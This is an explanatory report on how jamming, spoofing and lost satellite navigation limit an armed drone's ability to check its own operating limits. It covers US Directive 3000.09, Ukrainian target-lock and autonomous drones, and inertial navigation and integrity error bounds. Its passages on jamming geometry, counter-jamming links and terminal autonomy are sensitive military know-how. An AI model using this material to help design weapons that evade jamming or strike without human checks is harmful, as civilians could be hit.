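# How jamming and satellite navigation denial affect a weapon's ability to check its own operating limits

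## What a weapon's operating limits are, and what checking them requires

Many drones, missiles and loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it) carry software that can perform part of an attack without a person steering. Armed forces test such a weapon, and government lawyers review it, for use under particular conditions, such as a kind of terrain, a length of time, a class of target and working sensors. There is little evidence of how the weapon will behave outside those conditions, so something has to keep checking during the attack whether they still hold.

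Electronic warfare makes that harder. Jamming transmits noise that stops a receiver from picking up a radio signal. It can cut the control link, which carries commands to the weapon and video or status data back, if the link runs by radio or satellite rather than cable. It can also block satellite navigation (GNSS), the positioning and timing that GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou provide. Spoofing sends false satellite navigation signals, which cause the receiver to compute a wrong position or time. A weapon that has lost both its control link and satellite navigation has only its own software to determine whether it is still within its limits. How well the software can do this depends on the limits and the measurements each one requires.

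### The operating envelope

A weapon's operating envelope is the set of conditions (place, time, targets, weather, sensor state) for which its developers tested it and the responsible authorities approved it. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Instruments show the pilot most of those quantities. Instruments can also check some of a weapon's limits, but no instrument exists for others, such as the absence of civilians.

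The rest of the idea comes from automated driving, where engineers use the term "operational design domain" but disagree on what it means. Osborne and Hawkins list six published definitions in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. One covers the conditions the system was designed for, another covers everything a car might meet on the road, and a third covers the conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely. These sets of conditions can differ widely. A weapon may well meet jamming that its designers never planned for, and it may have worked so far only by luck in conditions that nobody tested. For weapons, the narrow sense is the useful one, covering only conditions backed by test evidence and an approval.

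The two York computer scientists start from the principle that engineers can demonstrate a system's safety only within a defined scope. With an ordinary machine, the definition can have gaps because a person supervises and reacts to surprises. Without that person, the designers must anticipate the surprises. Their model of the operating domain has an operational part (when the machine may run, for how long, which zones are off limits) and an environmental part (weather, light, sound, fixed and moving objects). They advise starting with a coarse description and adding detail through safety analysis, rather than listing every conceivable object. Moisture, for example, might matter because water lies on the driving surface or because it blurs a lens, and the engineers cannot tell which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. Their worked example is a robot that carries small packages,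 so it reasonably omits radio noise, which belongs near the top of the list for a weapon.

Osborne and Hawkins also assume that any autonomous system will eventually leave its domain. It may then be able to continue under restrictions, in what they call a reduced domain. If it cannot do so safely, it must hand control to a human or perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which for a car usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. The reduced domain extends an earlier proposal by Colwell and colleagues, who considered only changes in the vehicle itself. Osborne and Hawkins add changes in the surroundings and combinations of the two. Jamming is such a combination, because a change in the surroundings stops a receiver on board from working.

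Civil engineers need a defined context to argue that a system is safe, and lawyers need one for a legal review, in which a state examines whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states bound by it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules, including the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The result of a review depends on the circumstances of use. If tests show that a munition can distinguish tanks from trucks in open desert, a lawyer can approve it for that use, but the same tests don't justify approving it for use in a town, where the trucks may be civilian.

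The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those of the approved one. The enemy's expected jamming is therefore one of the conditions of approval. This clause covers only modified weapons, so much heavier jamming does not by itself trigger a new review of an unmodified one. Instead, the directive requires commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and certification, and requires the armed services to watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests.

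### The check in Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing paper for the US Congress. Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the January 2023 version states what a self-check has to achieve. Weapons must complete engagements as commanders and operators intended, within a time frame, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The York model gives a robot outside its domain a similar choice.

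This wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as pending on 24 July. Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to mention a new text, so the update's status is uncertain and the 2023 wording is the last confirmed version. The memorandum's definitions offer a hint of what the administration values. It defines reliability as performance "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". A weapon that is robust in this sense could keep working well beyond its operating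 limits without being able to detect that it had exceeded them.

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may steer it onto them. A drone with target lock, where a person picks the target and software follows it to impact, would probably count as semi-autonomous. When an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, the approving officials must verify before development that the design respects the limits of time and area. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the same standard but do not go through that senior review.

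The paragraph requires testing, training and doctrine together to give "sufficient confidence" of certain results, but it does not prescribe any particular device for achieving them. A designer could meet part of the requirement through hardware alone. For example, a munition whose battery lasts fifteen minutes will stay within a fifteen-minute flight limit without measuring anything. If the hardware does not enforce a limit, the operator has to check it, or the weapon must if the operator cannot. To do so, the weapon measures the present conditions, compares them with its operating limits, and acts on the result.

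Measuring time against the paragraph's time frame requires a clock. Checking the geographic area requires a position and an estimate of how wrong that position might be. Engineers express this estimate as an error bound, a distance that the true error should exceed only with a stated small probability. If the computed position is 300 metres inside the boundary and the error bound is 50 metres, the weapon is inside for practical purposes. If the error bound is 500 metres, the weapon could be on either side of the boundary. Checking the "other" constraints requires working sensors, such as a camera or radar to observe the target and a sensor that can detect fog or smoke.

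Position matters even when a weapon finds its target with its own seeker. The directive classes homing munitions that lock onto a target only after launch as semi-autonomous weapons. Their users rely on tactics to make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the operator's selected targets in view. Those tactics depend on the munition being where the planners expected. If a navigation error has carried it a kilometre to one side, the seeker will search different ground, and the munition may home in on something the operator did not select, even though it is working as designed.

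A weapon can check its limits only if they are stored on board in a form its computer can use. A rectangle of coordinates and an expiry time are easy to store. A requirement to act "consistent with commander and operator intentions" cannot be stored directly, so someone has to translate it into coordinates, times and target classes before launch. Some limits are not in the software. The US military uses certain weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could operate with full autonomy, and Tan notes that only doctrine and policy hold them to that. A monitor on board such a weapon may have no record of that rule and be unable to detect a breach.

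To act, the weapon needs either a way to break off the attack or a link to its operator. The jamming that blocks a measurement may also cut the link the weapon needs to consult the operator about it. The wording also covers a weapon that is *unable to complete* the engagement within its limits, but does not expressly mention one that is *unable to establish* whether it is within them. A cautious designer would treat the two cases alike, though the text does not clearly require this. What a weapon should do when it cannot establish whether it is within its limits is a separate question.

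The Department of Defense lists communications degradation, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of a "failure", and requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Before a weapon is fielded, officials must also confirm that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its environment, data inputs and use. A programme office does this monitoring over months or years, and it cannot replace a check in flight. Some projects may also lack such monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed ten officials on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons and some still at an early stage. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*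 (2026).

### Missing signals, false signals and worn sensors

Interference can spoil the measuring step in three ways, and they do very different damage to the steps that follow.

When jamming is strong enough, the satellite receiver stops computing a position and flags the loss, or the radio stops receiving commands. The software may not be able to tell a jammer from a hill in the way, but it registers that an input is missing and that the check is therefore incomplete. It can then break off or switch to a substitute such as dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known start plus measured motion and gets less accurate as errors add up.

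When a satellite navigation signal is spoofed, the receiver reports a healthy signal and a precise but false position. If that position is inside the permitted area, the software lets the weapon continue, and it attacks the wrong place even though every step of the check has run normally. Spoofing can also make a weapon well inside its area break off needlessly. The self-check will not raise an alarm unless an independent measurement contradicts the false position.

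Sensor degradation falls somewhere between these. Dust on a lens, low sun, smoke or a cold night can all make a camera's pictures worse without stopping the camera, and the recognition software keeps assigning labels and scores to them. Some of that information is still correct, but the software may have no good estimate of how much, and image recognition has nothing as well established as the error bound that navigation engineers use. This degradation can happen without an enemy, though an enemy can add to it with smoke or decoys.

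In practice, one case can lead to another. Weak jamming can make a position noisy for a while before the receiver loses it, and a receiver that has just lost the true signals may pick up false ones.

### Which limits a weapon can measure

The table lists typical limits and the measurement each one requires. The last column marks the limits that on-board sensors measured poorly even on a clear day without interference.

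| Limit | Measurement needed | Interference that removes or corrupts it | Measured well on board without interference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Position and its error bound | Jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation | Yes |
| Duration | Elapsed time | Almost none; spoofing, if the software sets its clock by satellite | Yes |
| Target type | Camera, infrared or radar image, plus recognition software | Sensor degradation, decoys | Partly: for targets and backgrounds close to those in the tests |
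| Weather | Visibility, wind, cloud, icing | Sensor degradation; jamming of the control link, which stops updates | **No**: mostly a forecast, or a guess from image quality |
| Sensor state | Self-tests, comparison between sensors | Gradual degradation | **No**: a dead sensor is obvious, a slowly worsening one is not |
| Civilian presence | Who is in the area, indoors as well as outdoors, and what they are doing | Sensor degradation; jamming of the control link, which cuts off the operator's view and fresh intelligence | **No** |

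Duration is the limit that jamming affects least. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day, so a weapon can keep to a forty-minute limit through any amount of jamming. Area is the limit affected most, because a weapon that loses satellite navigation loses a very accurate measure of its position.

Civilian presence is harder to check because the weapon can't measure it directly, even without jamming. A camera may show people in the open but not those in a cellar, and a person's appearance from above is poor evidence of whether he is a fighter. Commanders rely mainly on earlier surveillance, reports from the ground and the time of day. This information is already going out of date when the weapon takes off, and an operator needs the control link to update it. Planners can also substitute limits that are measurable, by confining the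 weapon to an area they believe is free of civilians and to a period for which they trust that belief. If the weapon then loses track of its position, it can no longer check the area limit or, therefore, the civilian limit that depends on it.

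## How jamming in Ukraine moved the end of an attack on board the drone

An operator watching the target through a drone's camera can make checks that no instrument on board can. If a bus pulls up beside the truck he is attacking, he can turn the drone away. In Ukraine, operators often lose the control link in the last seconds of an attack, and both armies now use software that finishes the attack without them. Most of these drones are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small, cheap aircraft that carry an explosive charge and that a pilot steers into the target by live video.

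### Why the link fails near the target

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so in open air the power reaching a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Suppose an operator and a jammer have identical transmitters. The drone is 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer, which is parked beside the target. The jammer is ten times closer, so its signal arrives 10 × 10 = 100 times stronger. If the drone flies on to within 250 metres of the jammer, the jammer's signal becomes more than 1,800 times stronger than the operator's.

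A defender therefore needs very little power. In the example, a jammer with a hundredth of the operator's power would still match his signal at 1 km. Real antennas are directional and real receivers tolerate some noise, which changes the numbers but not the trend. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers for its paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of only 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and large stations that disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers add to the interference, according to the commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces.

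The video signal travels the other way, from the drone to a receiver beside the operator. A jammer next to the target is about as far from that receiver as the drone is, so distance gives it no advantage over the drone's signal. An operator can therefore keep receiving video after the drone stops receiving commands, and watch civilians walk up to a target without being able to call off the attack.

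The ground can also block the link without any jammer. As an attacking drone descends, hills, buildings and finally the curve of the Earth get between it and the operator's antenna. Over flat ground, an operator with an antenna on a 4-metre mast loses line of sight to a drone 20 km away when it drops below about 8 metres. A ridge or a row of trees can cut the link while the drone is still much higher.

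An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link to the pilot either falls to the ground or continues straight on, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024). Armies once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor later reported them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), summarizing an article by the technology writer David Hambling, reports an estimate that jamming brings down at least half of all FPV drones before they reach a target.

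### New frequencies, relays and cable

The cheapest response is to change frequency. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Ukrainian FPV drones worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023. By 2025 they were using frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and newer digital links hop between frequencies many times during a flight. A jammer that cannot follow the hops has to spread its power over the whole range. If that range is 100 times as wide as the operator's signal, the jammer loses the hundredfold advantage it had at 1 km, but at 250 metres it is still about 18 times stronger than the signal. Changing frequency thus restores the link over most of the route but not reliably over the last few hundred metres, and it does not help when a hill blocks the signal.

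A relay drone gets the signal past the hill by hovering high between the operator and the attacking drone and passing signals in both directions. It also shortens the distance the control signal has to travel to the attacking drone. If the relay is 2 km from that drone, the signal from an equally powerful jammer 1 km away is only four times stronger than the control signal, instead of a hundred times. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cites a Russian military blogger who says Ukraine widely uses large "mothership" drones that carry smaller ones and relay signals to them. But a relay needs its own crew and airspace, and the link is lost if the enemy shoots it down. Bondar found that units could not always get one.

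Some longer-range drones relay their signals through satellites. A Ukrainian officer interviewed in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* said his unit had fitted Starlink terminals to fixed-wing attack drones. The terminals restore commands and video far beyond the operator's horizon, but the enemy can try to jam them too. In June 2026, a Ukrainian regiment reported destroying a six-vehicle Russian station built to jam Starlink, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Starlink Jammer Gets Hunted Down by Ukraine’s Drone Regiment, Video*.

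Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link by carrying commands and video through a hair-thin glass fibre that the drone unreels. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented a Russian drone of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Molloy reports that Ukrainian units had copied it a week later. One manufacturer told her that his company had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. In January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 km. Later reports give ranges of 40 to 50 km, and up to 65 km on the Russian side.

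The spool of fibre is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns more sluggishly. The cable also catches on trees, and in the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region pilots had to fly so slowly that soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, discarded fibre lay so thick on the ground that it wound around the running gear of vehicles and stopped them.

Even so, fibre-optic drones have spread quickly, from about a fifth of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses to 70 percent (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). Of the responses to jamming, cable is the best for checking a weapon's operating limits, because a person still does the checking. As long as the cable holds, the operator sees the camera's view until impact and can turn the drone away.

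### Target lock

Target lock lets the drone finish the attack after the link is lost. The idea predates fibre-optic drones. Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

Bondar describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, which manufacturers told her was one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on the video feed. If jamming interrupts him on the way, he can switch on a form of cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. When he sees a target, he marks it on the screen and activates the lock, and the software flies the drone from then on. On a similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the marked object from one video frame to the next while another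 flies the drone. A separate neural network updates the object's outline as its appearance changes.

While the link lasts, a VGI-9 pilot can adjust the aim slightly, for instance towards thinner armour. If the link drops, the pilot can no longer do this, but the software keeps guiding the drone because it needs only the camera. Locks work from about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions, well outside a jamming radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can lock onto the target before the drone comes within range of the jammer.

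The drone also takes a minute to cover each kilometre of that distance at 60 km/h. If it loses the link early in the run, nobody can intervene for the rest of the run. In that time, a targeted truck can stop next to a queue of people, or its crew can get out and surrender.

The tracking software would detect none of this. It looks for the part of each new frame that matches the object in the previous one, and steers towards it. It does not check whether the object is still a lawful target or ever was one, or whether civilians have come close. Following an image also does not keep the drone inside its permitted area. The VGI-9 can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h, and at that speed a truck travels 1.3 km in a minute, perhaps out of the fields and into a village. The drone will follow it there unless a separate function compares the drone's position with a boundary, and Bondar mentions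 no such function in either module.

Directive 3000.09, which does not bind Ukraine, would require a weapon in this position to break off the attack or ask its operator. A drone with plain target lock can do neither, because it has no onboard function for breaking off and jamming has cut its link to the operator. Bondar writes that Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions, but they can do so only while the link works. In practice, the pilot makes the last check on civilians, target and area when he activates the lock.

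A pilot may not fully control which target the drone hits. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, interviewed a pilot of Ukraine's 58th brigade with the call sign Mex. His system stores images of motorcycles, cars and other objects that its makers used to train it. He said he could mark a car while the drone was still 2 or 3 km away, and the software would adjust the mark to the car. This helps when the target is a few blurred pixels, but if two cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone hits. Mex's example was a strike at 20 km on what the reporters said "appeared to be" a Russian tank.

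### Drones that search for their own targets

In target lock, a person has picked the object, however loosely. Other systems search an area, recognise objects of certain types and propose them as targets or attack them. News reports call all of these "AI drones", which makes them hard to count. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview in a Ukrainian online newspaper, divides autonomy into separate functions: navigating to the area, detecting an object, identifying it, following it, deciding to attack and carrying out the attack. A drone can have any of these without the others. According to the Institute for the Study of War, drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently in mid-2025 and relied on people for that.

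The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine uses against supply trucks, is a middle case. Its software finds, classifies and ranks objects in the video, and an operator approves one before the drone attacks, according to UNITED24 Media. The operator does this over Starlink, so the Hornet needs a working link for longer than a drone with target lock does. If the link fails before the operator approves a target, the software has no human-approved target to attack.

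In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to bring drones close to Russian air bases, and it said the attack hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine, when some drones lost their signal, they continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target. People had chosen the bases and routes in advance. The software had to recognise the aircraft, and an enemy air base contains little else that it could mistake for one.

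A self-check is much harder on a road. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that Bondar interviewed, makes a module that recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. With an open-source autopilot, it can receive a mission to find and destroy targets within a specified zone and carry it out without communication. The zone is an area limit stored on board, which a self-check requires. But a label such as "minivan" doesn't indicate who is inside.

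The most serious recent report concerns a Russian Molniya drone that hit a person at a petrol station in the autumn of 2026. LB.ua reported that it carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running neural networks, with stored images of the terrain and code listing the types of target it was to recognise and attack. Unnamed specialists concluded that the drone had made the decision to strike by itself. If they are right, no operator had to be present when the person became the target. The evidence is better than a video clip because it includes the computer, but it comes from one side in the war, and no independent examination seems to have been published.

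### How common these systems are

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI-based autonomy, about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year. Bondar, whose evidence ends at about that time, judged that real autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In June 2025, Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* still cited a finding by the Institute for the Study of War that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale. By that November, Pavlov and Hunder reported dozens of different systems in Ukrainian service, some installed in thousands of drones, though people in the industry told them the software often still needed improvement.

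The fullest account from 2026 comes from Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Regiment of unmanned systems. He spoke to Business Insider in August, and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed the interview at length. He said many Ukrainian drones now have target lock, which he finds "very useful" because operators so often lose the signal before impact. Some drones also follow a route without help by matching camera images to stored satellite maps. But he said all the systems now on the battlefield still have people in the control loop to a considerable degree. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports his remarks the same way, so a translation error is unlikely, though it and the UNIAN article both rely on the same interview.

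Zhluktenko gave no numbers. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's accelerator for defence technology companies, reported that use of drones with autonomy grew tenfold in half a year, according to LB.ua. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since a tenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.5 to 5 percent of all drones or from 5 to 50 percent. The figure may also count every drone with any autonomous function, even if that function is only navigation.

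Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that the LITAVR, a drone from the company F-Drones, identifies the target and guides itself until impact, while the operator controls only its speed in the last phase. In June 2026 the ministry announced that another company had automated 95 percent of the attack cycle of an interceptor, a drone that attacks other drones. It did not explain what the percentage measures. The operator still makes the most important decision by picking the enemy drone and ordering the attack.

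Practitioners doubt that the rest of the attack will move on board soon. Several spoke to the Ukrainian agency UNN for *Without GPS and constant communication*. One expert accepted that an operator might guide a drone to an area and leave it to search there after the link fails. He was more worried about a drone flying 200 km by itself, because an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, said a human should make the final decision, although her company's drones can compare the view below with a map and correct their final approach. The Norwegian journalist Valle wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) that pilots still flew the drones manually up to the target, and that full autonomy was hardly desirable militarily, even if technically possible.

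Manufacturers are more optimistic. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that he expected "practically autonomous" robot operations in combat within 12 months. Such forecasts have a mixed record. In October 2026, the interviewee in LB.ua declined to say whether an earlier prediction of fully autonomous drones by the end of that year still held.

This evidence suggests that target lock has become an ordinary feature of drones in Ukraine, though the share of drones that have it is unknown. Systems that propose targets for an operator to approve are in regular use against Russian supply routes. A few reports, which are hard to verify, describe drones that search for and strike targets without a human choosing them.

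### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

In a Reuters article of 18 July 2024, Max Makarchuk, who led Brave1's work on AI, said that most FPV units hit their target with 30 to 50 percent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He predicted a rate of around 80 percent for drones with AI systems, which companies were still developing at the time. Articles about these drones often present his prediction as the hit rate that AI achieves.

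By March 2025, developers were claiming that their existing products could already do what had been predicted. According to Euromaidan Press, the commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, who gave his name as Michael, disputed this in Hambling's article. He said his unit had tried the technology a couple of times with "quite inconclusive" results, because the target had to stand out clearly from the background. He thought a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could also reach 80 percent.

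CSIS reports an even larger improvement in hit rate, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and says that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. Some of those companies sell the modules. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the pilots' skill. The same study puts skilled operators at 30–50 percent without AI, so reaching 70–80 percent would roughly double their hit rate, whereas novices would improve at least threefold. The study also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, because a unit needs about eight drones for one hit at a 12 percent hit rate and between one and two at 75 percent.

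Nobody seems to have published an audited count since then. A useful count would compare drones with and without target lock in the same sector and season, against similar targets, and make clear whether its hit rate is per launch or per successful lock. Those two rates could differ widely, because pilots presumably use the lock when they have a clear view of a distinct object, and those attacks would succeed more often anyway.

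Even a reliable hit rate would not show whether drones stayed within their operating limits, because it counts only how often a drone struck something the unit recorded as its target. It does not measure how often that object was the wrong one, or how often a pilot with a working link would have turned the drone away at the last moment.

### Whether jamming was the cause

The people who build and use these drones mostly say they do so because of jamming. Makarchuk said in 2024 that Brave1 was already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. Mex said his unit "simply could not hit" the target of his 20 km strike without the additional guidance. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, who have all worked on force development or policy for the US Department of Defense, write in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that other methods of guidance, including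 autonomy, are "vital" where jamming degrades or destroys the link.

Ukraine also had reasons besides jamming to automate the end of an attack. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Bondar found wide agreement among commanders that machines should replace people at the front wherever possible. Steering an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less. Autonomy might also let one operator manage several drones at once. The head of Swarmer, a company that links drones into groups, told Reuters that human pilots struggled with operations involving more than five drones.

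Delay in the video link is another reason to move the end of an attack on board the drone. Bondar says the delay can reach two or three seconds, and a vehicle at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time. Even without jamming, a pilot may then be steering at a place the vehicle has already left, whereas software on board works from the current frame.

The further away the target is, the higher up the drone loses contact as it descends. The Fourth Law expected its module for fixed-wing drones to add 48 to 96 km to their operating distance by dealing with this problem. Drones that use satellite links can also lose contact, because a steep dive or sharp turn can point the antenna away from the satellite just when the operator most needs the link. Zhluktenko gave this as one of the reasons for target lock on the Hornet.

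The Latvian company Origin Robotics developed its Blaze interceptor for reasons that have little to do with jamming. Its chief executive told Business Insider that small armies need autonomy because they lack infantry. After a person confirms the attack, the Blaze tracks and intercepts its target autonomously, but it destroys itself if it loses the link. A drone can therefore have terminal autonomy without continuing its attack after the link fails.

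The spread of fibre-optic cable is another reason to doubt that jamming simply led to autonomy. Jamming drove the adoption of cable at least as directly, and a drone controlled by cable needs no autonomy. If the National Guard's 70 percent is typical of other units, which is uncertain, the most common response to jamming at short range in 2026 was to keep the pilot connected. The case for target lock is strongest where cable does not reach or would snag.

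Jamming helps explain why the end of the attack was automated first, but the shortage of soldiers does not. An army that mainly wanted to save its pilots' time would begin with the long flight to the target, which takes up most of that time. The last kilometre takes about a minute, but the link is most likely to fail then because the small jammers sit around the target. Another explanation is that companies tend to start with what is easy, and Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, called the final lock and guidance "relatively easy" to automate. Jamming probably made this step urgent, and cheap cameras and free image-recognition software made it possible.

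Armies would very likely keep target lock even if the jamming stopped, because delay, distance and steep dives would still interrupt the pilot's control. Whoever sets such a drone's operating limits should therefore treat losing the control link during the final approach as a normal condition, and test what the drone does during that minute.

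## Keeping track of position without satellite navigation

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a weapon's software needs another source of position to keep checking an area limit. It can use dead reckoning from the last reliable position, or match sensor readings to a stored map. Dead reckoning works anywhere, but its error keeps growing. Map matching can remove that error in the places where it works.

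### How errors build up in dead reckoning

The oldest form of dead reckoning needs only a compass, a speed and a clock. A drone whose compass is wrong by one degree ends up about 3.5 km to one side after 200 km, and 17 km after 1,000 km. Wind adds to the error, because an airspeed sensor measures speed through the air, not over the ground. An unmeasured wind of 5 metres per second carries a drone 3 km in ten minutes.

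Inertial navigation uses accelerometers and gyroscopes instead of satellite signals. The gyroscopes measure rotation, which the software uses to work out which way the weapon is pointing. With that orientation, it converts the accelerometer readings into north, east and vertical accelerations, and subtracts gravity. It then adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, and velocity over time to get position. A radio jammer cannot block these measurements, because the sensors receive no signal from outside.

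The double addition makes small errors grow quickly. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b. After t seconds the computed velocity is wrong by b × t. The position error is the sum of that growing velocity error over the whole period, which is the area of a triangle with base t and height b × t:

position error = ½ × b × t²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

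Gyroscopes usually do more damage than accelerometers. If the computed orientation is slightly tilted, the software subtracts gravity in the wrong direction and mistakes the remainder for horizontal movement. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, works through a tilt of 0.05 degrees, which leaves a false acceleration of 0.0086 metres per second squared. By the formula above, that produces an error of 3.9 m in 30 seconds. (Woodman prints 7.7 m, apparently because he left out the factor of one half.)

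He also tested a 30-gram sensor unit designed for tracking human movement. He left it lying still for 500 one-minute runs, so any movement it computed was an error. After a minute the average error was 153 m, nearly all of it horizontal. Removing the accelerometer noise from the data made almost no difference, which confirmed that the gyroscopes were the cause. Adding magnetometers, which sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, cut the error to around 5 m. Small sensors have improved since 2007, but their errors still accumulate in the same way.

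The formula overstates the error on long flights. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, teaching material for American test pilots, explains that horizontal errors swing back and forth with a period of 84.4 minutes. As the software levels itself against gravity, the position error feeds back into the tilt, which partly corrects the error and then overshoots. In the example, this lowers the error by less than a tenth in the first 13 minutes, so the simple formula is good enough for a short flight.

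### Error bounds in civil aviation

No instrument can display the actual position error in flight, since that would require knowing the true position. Civil aviation therefore manages the risk that an aircraft relies on a wrong position without a warning. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the alert limit as the largest error that an operation, such as a runway approach, can tolerate. The time-to-alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding that limit and an effective warning. The integrity risk is the probability that, at some point in the operation, the system declares its position usable while the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning arrives within the time-to-alert.

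During the flight, the software compares its error bound with the alert limit. If the bound is smaller, the crew can keep using the position. If it is larger, the software withdraws the position and the crew turns to other instruments, even though the true error may be tiny.

An error bound is much stricter than an advertised accuracy figure. If errors follow a normal bell curve, 95 percent of them lie within about 2 standard deviations of zero, but a bound that the error may exceed only once in 100,000 cases has to extend to about 4.4. Real errors often include more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, so the bound has to be wider still.

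Satellite receivers on aircraft bound their position error using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance to each satellite and needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. With five or more, it can check the measurements against each other. It finds the position that fits them best, calculates what each distance should be from there, and adds up the squared differences between the calculated and measured distances. If the total exceeds a threshold, at least one measurement is probably faulty.

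Some faults pass this test because they shift the computed position while leaving the measurements almost consistent. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, use a bound that allows for them:

error bound = g × λ + k × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the position error caused by ordinary noise, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to meet the permitted risk. The term λ is the largest mismatch a fault could produce and still have a non-negligible chance of passing the test. The position error that could go undetected is g times λ, where g is the position error per unit of mismatch for the worst fault.

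Engineers have to make assumptions about how many measurements can fail at once and how often, because the bound would be infinite if every measurement could be wrong by any amount. For satellites, they can base these assumptions on years of monitoring records.

RAIM cannot help a weapon whose satellite signals are all jammed, because it has no signals to compare. The same principle applies to other sensors, but the assumptions behind the error bound then need separate evidence. Yan and colleagues distinguish the reliability of this bound from accuracy. A system with a large error is still safe if its bound grows too and it warns the user in time. Another system may have a small error at a given moment but consistently compute bounds that are too small, for example because engineers assumed that the errors of two sensors were independent when they share a source.

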